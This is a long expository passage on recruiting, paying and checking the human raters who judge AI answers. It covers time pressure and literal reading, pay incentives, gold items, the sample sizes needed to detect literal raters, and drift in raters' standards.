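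The two groups differed in more than time. Those who waited also saw the sentences again next to the question and had to write a brief explanation of their answers. Those who were hurried had to answer from memory, and people tend to remember the gist of a text better than its exact words. Writing an explanation could also favor the literal verdict, because "The sign says no shoes, and she wore shoes" is easier to defend than a judgment about whether clean soles matter. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

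### Waiting or explaining?

Two further experiments in the same paper help distinguish between these explanations. Flanagan and colleagues varied how easily people could guess a rule's purpose from its wording. For example, most people would guess that a ban on shoes is meant to keep the floor clean, but fewer would guess that it is meant to reduce noise. Participants read the purpose in both cases. In one experiment, 404 people had no time limit or forced wait, and in the other, 1,204 people worked under the same two conditions as before.

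People rated how firmly they considered an act a violation on a four-point scale. The table shows the rating for breaking only a rule's wording minus the rating for breaking only its purpose, so a positive number means that wording mattered more. The figures combine groups that were given different information about the person's knowledge of the purpose, because this difference had little effect.

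| | Obvious purpose | Obscure purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit or forced wait | −0.22 | +0.66 |
| 4 seconds to answer | −0.19 | +0.50 |
| 15-second wait | +0.37 | +0.77 |

When the purpose was obvious, people without a time limit gave nearly the same verdicts as people in a hurry, and only those who had to wait leaned toward the wording. Making people wait, reread the rule and explain themselves may therefore have made them more literal than usual, rather than haste making anyone less literal. This explanation rests on a comparison between separate experiments, so it isn't conclusive, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that people become literal whenever they have time to think.

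Research on language models has not shown that longer reasoning generally makes them more literal. Nunes and colleagues varied how much some models reasoned before judging cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. Most models showed no detectable change, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to the rule's purpose when they reasoned more. Models and people may differ in this respect, so a company that uses a model to rate answers can't assume that extra time will affect it as it would a person.

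A quick verdict that departs from a rule's wording may not reflect what the rule's author wanted. In another of their experiments, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 students rules with either good or bad purposes. One was a speed limit that a king had introduced either to make roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Defeating a good purpose raised ratings of violation by about two points on a seven-point scale, whereas defeating a bad one had no significant effect. The students seem to have asked whether the person did something wrong, because both kinds of purpose should have counted if they were trying to work out what the rule-maker intended.

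A rater might similarly prefer the omelette because she thinks food should taste good, without considering the user. She would be right if the user agreed with her, but wrong if the user had stopped eating butter. Her quick judgment would look like the intended reading on this item, but might not help with the next one.

### How both results could be true

Haste may favor whichever reading comes to mind first, which would reconcile the two sets of experiments. In the rule experiments, participants had just read the purpose and could see at once whether someone had dirtied the floor. In the sentence experiments, they had to work out that "some" implied "not all", and nothing bad happened if they didn't. This would also explain why people in a hurry put purpose first only when it was easy to guess from the rule.

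On this account, deadlines should increase literal readings mainly on requests that are already hard to understand, such as an unfamiliar medical question or a request that makes sense only in light of an earlier conversation. They should have little effect on how raters read the garbled sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", because its purpose is clear almost immediately.

The time scales also differ. Bott and Noveck's participants had about one or three seconds, and participants in the rule experiments had at least 15 seconds to read before they answered. A rater with three minutes has far longer than either group, but she also has more to read. The time limit may affect her judgments less through how quickly she understands a sentence than through what she skips to finish on time. She might skim the request and look for something she can check quickly, as some of OpenAI's 2019 raters may have done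 with copied sentences. That would make her judge more literally even if haste has no direct effect on how people interpret words.

The results are also a reason to be careful about requiring written explanations, which many projects do partly to make raters think. If explaining a choice makes people favor the reading that is easiest to defend, the requirement could make their ratings more literal. Asking raters to write down what the user wanted before they see the answers would also slow them down, but it would direct their attention to the user's purpose rather than to defending their choice.

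### What higher pay buys

Raising pay won't necessarily make raters more careful. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, asked 611 workers on Mechanical Turk to put traffic photographs in chronological order. They randomly assigned workers to receive nothing extra, one cent, five cents or ten cents for each set of two to four photographs. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

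Mason and Watts explained this partly by what workers thought they deserved. Workers paid one cent thought about five cents would be fair, those paid five thought about eight, and those paid ten thought about 13. Higher pay raised workers' idea of a fair wage, so even the best-paid felt underpaid and had little reason to feel they owed better work.

In a second experiment, workers looked for words hidden in grids of letters. Some were paid for each word they found, and others for each puzzle they completed. Those paid by the puzzle found more words per puzzle, even though they cost less, so the method of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying raters more per comparison may therefore not make them think more carefully, since it gives them a stronger reason to finish one quickly and start another.

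Workers could find the correct order of the photographs by looking harder. It is less clear that extra effort helps a rater with the dinner request, because she can't look up what the user had in the kitchen. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work helped on tasks where extra effort produced better results, such as proofreading, but not on all tasks. Judging intent probably includes both kinds of task, since rereading a long request may reveal a detail that explains what the user wants but can't supply one the user left out.

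Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a wider range of incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. They randomly divided 2,055 Mechanical Turk workers among 14 conditions and had them answer the same questions about the content of a website. Some conditions offered money for accuracy and others relied on social motives such as trust or solidarity, but most made little difference.

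The two schemes that clearly improved accuracy combined a financial incentive with a reason to think about other workers' answers. In one, workers predicted how others would respond, and the researchers told them a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum would use these predictions to reward truthful answers. In the other, workers stood to lose money if their answers disagreed with the majority. Shaw and colleagues thought workers might have considered the questions more carefully because they had to imagine how others would answer, or because the unfamiliar rules made them pay attention.

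Their questions had correct answers that most careful people could find on the website, so thinking about what the majority would say led workers toward the correct answer. When a request's wording and intent diverge, the majority might go by the wording. In Hannikainen's matching game, players who wanted to agree with a partner kept closer to a rule's wording. A penalty for disagreement could therefore make raters more accurate on ordinary requests and more literal on requests like the one for dinner. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss the more literal ratings.

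### Paying preference raters for quality

Preference ratings are harder to reward than answers about a website, because reasonable people can disagree about which of two answers is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a standard economic model in which an employer can't see how hard someone works and must base a bonus on an imperfect test of the results. They concluded that a bonus can benefit both the company and its raters if the company has a good way to assess quality and a suitable contract. Their argument is mainly mathematical, illustrated with real preference data, so it doesn't show how paid raters would respond.

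Such a bonus could be expensive, as the running example shows. Suppose a researcher checks all 100 of a rater's comparisons and pays a bonus if at least 73 match. A careful rater, who matches 75% of the time on average, has about a 72% chance of earning the bonus. A rater who always reads literally matches 70% of the time on average and has about a 29% chance. Judging by intent raises the chance of a bonus by about 43 percentage points.

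If judging by intent also takes two extra unpaid minutes per comparison, it costs the rater about $47 of her time at $14 an hour. The bonus would have to be at least $47 / 0.43, or about $109, to make that worthwhile. A careful rater would earn it about 72% of the time, so it would cost the company an average of about $79 per careful rater. Her basic pay for the 100 comparisons is $117, so the company would spend about two-thirds more on careful raters, before paying the researcher who checks their work. A much smaller bonus would be enough if most of the checked items were divergent, because the two raters' scores would then be far apart. The bonus could also be smaller if the intended reading were obvious and took no extra time to find.

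Field experience doesn't settle how much pay matters either. In Stureborg and colleagues' project on vaccine messages, agreement rose by about 16 points after the researchers increased pay, but they had also dropped 92% of the raters. Surge AI's $300 rate probably attracts people with more expertise than Volga Partners' $24 does, so even much better ratings from Surge AI's raters wouldn't show that higher pay makes the same person more careful.

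No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of pay or time limits on raters' judgments of intent. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning raters to hourly or per-task pay and to short or long time limits. Each rater would judge about 20 items whose literal wording and intent diverge, mixed in with ordinary ones. Researchers would also need to vary separately whether raters explain their choices in writing, to distinguish the effect of explaining from the effect of having more time.

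## Gold items and rater drift: what quality control can detect

Many projects use gold items to catch raters who click at random. But researchers usually choose items with undisputed answers, and a rater can get all of those right while reading every request literally. A few items where the literal and intended readings lead to different ratings would be a much better test, provided the researchers could agree on the answers. Projects also have to keep testing raters after they pass, because their standards can change.

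### How OpenAI checked its math raters

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training models to reason, describes one such system in detail. Raters labeled each step of AI-written math solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing nearly 1.1 million labels on about 100,000 solutions.

Researchers made gold items by marking the steps in a solution that a rater could reasonably call incorrect, then checked whether raters called those steps incorrect. Before the main phase, every rater completed 30 gold items, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, OpenAI designated another 10 to 20 problems as gold items and gave them to raters at random. It removed raters whose work had declined too much, and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

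Gold items suit this task because a step in a calculation is usually right or wrong, and raters could see the correct final answer. But one distinction in the guidelines depended on what a step was for. A neutral step is correct and reasonable, while a positive step also makes progress toward the solution. A rater who checked only the algebra could confuse the two, and the gold items would not have revealed it because they tested only whether raters caught incorrect steps. The confusion would have done little harm here, since OpenAI counted neutral steps as positive when it scored solutions.

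### Why a literal rater passes

Projects that compare whole answers also tend to test raters on clear cases. Lyu and colleagues admitted raters to their HREF study only if they judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Someone guessing at random would have about a 1% chance of passing. Of the 50 people who took the test, 16 got in. On the study's real pairs, a rater who had passed matched the majority of the other three only 67% of the time. The test kept out careless people but was little help in predicting how the rest would judge a close pair.

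Like gold items, the comprehension checks that Glaese and colleagues wrote for Sparrow's raters had clear answers. A rater who always reads the guidance literally would pass both tests about as easily as one who judges by intent, because the two approaches lead to the same answer on nearly every clear item.

Some checks are even easier to pass. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of people's opinions about AI-generated images, included five attention checks, all with the expected answer "Not at all harmful". A rater who gave that answer to every image would have passed. The researchers guarded against this by also flagging suspicious patterns, such as inconsistent answers, and reviewing those raters' work by hand.

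An item can still be divergent, and so expose a literal reader, when its answer is obvious to people. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models ignore a preference that a user has asked them to remember when it doesn't suit the task. In one example, a user who likes jokes and emojis needs a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. Taken literally, the preference applies to every letter, but nobody would want jokes in this one. Human annotators decided when each preference should apply, and the researchers kept only cases with a clear answer. Gemini 3 Pro still applied unsuitable preferences 86% of the time.

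Yoon and colleagues dropped every case on which people might reasonably differ, which also removed the cases where a rater's habits would matter most. The dinner request, with its omelette fried in butter, might not have been clear enough to keep. A rater who refuses to put jokes in a letter to a court clerk could still mark down the omelette for its butter.

### How many gold items it takes

In the earlier example, a careful rater matched the researchers 75% of the time, and one who always read literally matched them 70% of the time. Suppose a company wants to detect that gap with randomly chosen gold items. By the usual statistical standards, it would accept a 5% chance of singling out a rater whose true rate is 75%, and want an 80% chance of detecting one whose true rate is 70%. The number of items it needs is

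n = (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30))² / 0.05² ≈ 610

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. HREF's raters spent about three minutes on each comparison, so 600 gold items would take one rater 30 hours. If gold items made up a tenth of her work, she would finish 300 hours of rating before the company could judge her. A rater who reads literally only half the time has a gap half as large, and detecting her would take about 2,400 items.

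Random items are inefficient because only about 60 of the 600 would be divergent. On the other 540, the literal and intended readings lead to the same answer, so those items can't show which reading a rater uses, and her ordinary mistakes on them make her errors on the divergent items harder to detect. A company could instead give each rater eight divergent items and flag anyone who gets three or fewer right.

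| Rater | Expected score on divergent items | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Always reads literally | 25% | 89% |
| Reads literally half the time | 50% | 36% |
| Careful | 75% | 2.7% |

Eight items are too few to catch someone who reads literally half the time. If the company used 20 items and flagged anyone who got 12 or fewer right, it would catch 87% of such raters but also flag 10% of careful ones.

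These figures assume that careful raters do as well on divergent items as on ordinary ones. If careful raters matched the researchers on only 65% of divergent items, and literal raters on 35%, the eight-item test would catch 71% of literal raters and wrongly flag 11% of careful ones.

A flag is also less reliable when literal raters are rare. If ten raters in a team of 100 always read literally, the test should flag about nine of them and two or three careful raters. If only two do, most of those flagged will be careful raters caught by chance. A company should therefore talk to a flagged rater about her choices before removing her.

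A habit shared by the whole team is easier to detect. If 40 raters each judged a different divergent item, a careful team would get about 30 right and a literal team about 10. The items need to differ because if all 40 raters judged the dinner request, their answers would mostly reflect their opinions about butter.

### Inspecting real work instead

Some projects check a sample of finished work instead of planting items in advance. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose annotators judged AI-generated video, the researchers inspected a random 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of that sample had errors, a different annotator relabeled the whole batch.

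The advantage is that an inspector sees whatever real requests contain, including divergent items that nobody thought to write. But the threshold is too lenient to catch a rare mistake reliably. Suppose a rater labels 100 items and misreads only the ten divergent ones. An inspector who checks 20 of the 100 will find two errors on average, but needs three to reject the batch. Even an inspector who never misses an error will reject it only about one time in three. Even then, a second annotator with the same habit would make the same mistakes. Sorting the errors by type would help more than lowering the threshold, since two errors of the same kind are worth asking about.

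### Who decides the right answer

Gold items need an answer key, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has no true labels. Even the researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summary project agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

As calculated earlier, that figure could mean that each researcher, judging independently, finds the better answer about 84% of the time. A key written by one researcher would then be wrong on about 16% of items. If the company kept only items on which two researchers agreed, it would keep about 73% of them, and about 3.5% of those would have wrong answers. With three researchers, it would keep about 60%, and fewer than 1% of those would have wrong answers.

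To end up with eight items, three researchers would therefore need to start with about 13 divergent ones. If one comparison in ten is divergent, they would have to read more than 130 comparisons. This would take each researcher about a day, which is feasible for a large project. The error rates are optimistic, however, because researchers who work together may misread a user in the same way.

A wrong answer key does more damage if the company also uses it to train raters. If the key lists the four-ingredient bake as the right answer to the dinner request, but the user would have preferred the omelette, a careful rater fails the item, reads an explanation of her supposed mistake, and learns to read requests more literally.

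The company can avoid much of this guessing by having its own staff write requests and record what they want before anyone sees an answer. It can also alter existing items. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) took data whose correct answers they knew and introduced the kinds of errors that crowdworkers tended to miss. Each altered item had a known answer and tested for a particular mistake. Because the process was automated, nobody had to write hundreds of items by hand.

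The same approach could produce divergent items in pairs. One version of the dinner request might add, "There's nothing else in my kitchen, not even salt." Another might add, "I've got the usual basics, like butter and salt." The bake is right for the first user and the omelette for the second. A careful rater should switch her choice, while one who responds just to the word "only" would pick the bake both times. The extra sentence makes the answer key much more reliable, but it also leaves the rater less to infer, so someone could pass this test and still misread a user who explained less.

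### Letting a model pick the gold items

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a cheaper source of gold items for preference data. They argue that a good gold item has an answer that is certain and looks like the rest of the work. They run a reward model over the unlabeled comparisons and select those where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On most of the six public datasets, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred items, with human experts filtering the model's candidates.

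A study with 90 annotators on Prolific compared realistic gold items with the instructed kind common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed any, and the gap was larger for the realistic items. This makes sense because an annotator can spot an instructed item at a glance and then go back to skimming.

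The method would be much worse at finding literal raters. One of the paper's models of annotators describes each person by a commitment level, θ. With probability θ, she judges properly, and otherwise she tosses a coin. On an item with a certain answer, her chance of being right is

θ + (1 − θ) / 2

A literal rater who gets nearly all the clear items right would have an estimated θ close to 1. That estimate correctly reflects her effort, but the model cannot represent someone who works hard at applying the wrong standard.

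Selecting for certainty also leaves out most divergent items, because a reward model usually scores them with less certainty. It would be worse if the model had been trained on literal raters' judgments and scored the bake higher with high certainty. The dinner request could then become a gold item with the wrong answer unless the experts who filter the candidates caught it.

Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that when a bonus depends on gold items, adding more of them helps less than it would if a rater's effort were fixed. With fixed effort, the uncertainty in whether she passes would fall exponentially as the number of items, n, grew. But a rater who is almost sure to pass can reduce her effort until she is only just above the cutoff, so even with the best contract, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At that rate, going from 25 items to 100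 would cut the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

### What raters learn from the answers

Workers also learn from gold items, sometimes more than researchers intend. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*. Mechanical Turk workers judged product search results from an online retailer, and a result counted as "matching" only if it fit the query's most likely intent. For the query "iphone", a phone matched but a phone case didn't, even though the case's listing would contain the word.

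Workers first had to pass a section of 20 gold items. After that, they saw five more for every 20 ordinary results, and whenever they made a mistake, they got an explanation of the right answer. The researchers expected many workers to skip the instructions and look at them only after an error, so the gold items in effect served as those workers' guidelines.

The 255 workers each did one of five versions of the task, which differed only in their gold items. "Not matching" was the right answer for between 8% and 84% of the gold items, depending on the version, and for 82.67% of the real items. As the share of "not matching" gold items rose, individual accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, partly because workers were more willing to give the common answer. A worker who always answered "not matching" would have scored higher than 79%.

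Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.67%, when the gold answers were most balanced, and 85% accurate when the gold answers roughly matched the real mix. The difference is small, and the researchers ran each version only once, but it is a reason not to let one answer dominate among the gold items. Le and colleagues did not report separate results for cases like the phone case, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations taught workers to judge by intent.

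A company that added divergent gold items would face the same problem. If the right answer always departed from the user's words, raters would soon learn to prefer answers that ignore instructions. The set would need about as many items where the user means exactly what they say, such as someone with a nut allergy asking for a cake without nuts.

### Choosing raters who agree with each other

A company could also test many applicants and keep those who agree most. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried this on Mechanical Turk to find people to judge summaries. They started with 200 experienced workers, who judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was grammatical and whether it captured the most important information. The researchers compared the answers with their own. An attention check removed 62 people, and only 26 made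 at most one mistake. Those 26 could then take a longer test of 40 summaries, which 12 finished. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

These workers were much more consistent than unscreened ones. On a later task, judging how much of one summary's information also appeared in another, eight of them had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the tests. On the 40-summary test, the best-matched pair of workers had a kappa of 0.55, while the best-matched pair among three researchers had 0.27.

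On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts'. The 95% interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, was too wide to show whether the workers agreed with the experts. GPT-4's scores on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts'. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their method finds workers who agree with one another but can't guarantee that they are right.

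A group selected this way could easily share a habit of judging by literal wording. Two people who check a summary against an article sentence by sentence will agree more often than two who each ask what a reader would need from it. The first test used the researchers' own answers, which should help, but it contained only three summaries.

Ongoing checks based on agreement have a similar weakness, because in a team of mostly literal raters, the outlier would be the one who judged by intent. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, began with a quiz on stories that experts had annotated. After every batch, the researchers calculated each annotator's agreement with the others and time spent per story, then graded the outliers' work by hand. They had other annotators redo about 360 responses. Hand grading could keep a rater who judges by intent when automatic removal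 would exclude her, but only if the grader also judges by intent.

Passing an entry test also doesn't guarantee good work later. One worker who made at most one mistake in Zhang and colleagues' first test agreed poorly with everyone on the longer one. Activity records showed that this worker usually submitted tasks in less time than the researchers estimated it would take to read the article. Their estimate assumed a slow reading speed of 130 words a minute, so the worker may have read quickly, but removing those answers raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

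### Do raters' standards drift?

Even a conscientious rater can gradually change the standard she applies. The best measurements of this drift come from examinations, where many people score essays over several days. Researchers usually estimate how strict each scorer is with a statistical model in which

log odds of giving a score rather than the next one down = student's ability − scorer's severity − difficulty of reaching that score

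If they estimate severity separately for each day, they can see whether it moves.

Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, applied such a model to 16 trained raters who scored writing by 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. At the end, the raters scored the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for other kinds of change in scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale.

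These scorers had training and a written rubric, so drift is probably common among AI raters too, but not all of it would matter. When a rater compares two answers, a change in severity largely cancels out. If she becomes stricter, she thinks less of both the bake and the omelette, and still prefers the same one. Severity matters when raters score answers one at a time, as HelpSteer2's raters did. A drift toward literal reading would matter in both cases, because it lowers her opinion of the omelette and raises her opinion of the bake.

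There is little published evidence on how people who rate AI output change over time. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), two graduate students in education rated answers from an AI teaching assistant. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. The drop could easily be due to chance. If the final figure includes the first 80 answers, agreement on the later ones may have been somewhat lower than 0.78. If both students had drifted in the same direction, their agreement might not have changed.

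OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used a better check for drift. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred the human-written ones. That rate should have changed if raters' standards had, but it stayed constant within the noise.

Repeating the same kind of comparison separates a change in the raters from a change in the material. Raw agreement can't, because the answers raters see usually change during a project. In OpenAI's math project, 85% of the solutions in the first phase had the correct final answer. That share fell to 13% in the second phase, when the researchers looked for convincing wrong solutions. Raters could have made more mistakes then without changing their standards.

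The 2020 check would have caught a large shift in taste, such as a new dislike of long summaries, but it could have missed a drift toward literal reading. Suppose a tenth of the repeated comparisons were divergent, the literal reading always favored the model's summary, and every rater went from careful to always literal. The model's share of wins on the divergent comparisons would rise from 25% to 75%. That would move the overall rate by only five points, while the difference between two batches of 200 repeated comparisons each would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. If the literal reading favored the human-written summary as often as the model's, the overall rate wouldn't move.

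An average can also hide changes in individual raters, since one may become more literal while another becomes less so. The summary project's baseline model went through several versions, so the comparison stayed strictly the same only while one version was in use. A constant rate also doesn't prove that the standard was correct, because raters who read literally from the first day would have passed this check every time.

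Giving raters old items again would reveal individual changes, but people are inconsistent even after a few days. In the test described near the beginning, ten people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time after three days. A company would therefore need to compare how often a rater switches toward the literal answer with how often she switches away from it. If the two rates are equal, she is probably just inconsistent. Using new divergent gold items each month would be simpler, and raters couldn't recognize them.

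### When the guidelines change

A rater's choices can also change because the company changed its instructions. Between training and final evaluation, the InstructGPT project moved truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A rater who followed both sets of instructions correctly would have judged the advertisement for herbal tea differently the second time, and a check that ignored the date of each rating would have counted this as drift.

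Timing can help distinguish the effects of a revision from drift. A revision should change raters' choices soon after it takes effect, and mostly on the items it concerns, while drift is more gradual. But raters don't all absorb a revision at once. Some corrections also reach them informally, through a chat room or teaching material like OpenAI's notes on common mistakes in math, and these can change what raters do even though the written guidelines stay the same.

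Gold items go out of date as well. If the researchers revise the guidelines but not the answer key, the most attentive raters will start to fail them. The company should record which version of the guidelines each answer follows, and have researchers answer the gold items again after every revision. It could also leave a few raters on the old guidelines for a week or two and give everyone the same items. If both groups' choices shift, the revision can't be the only cause.
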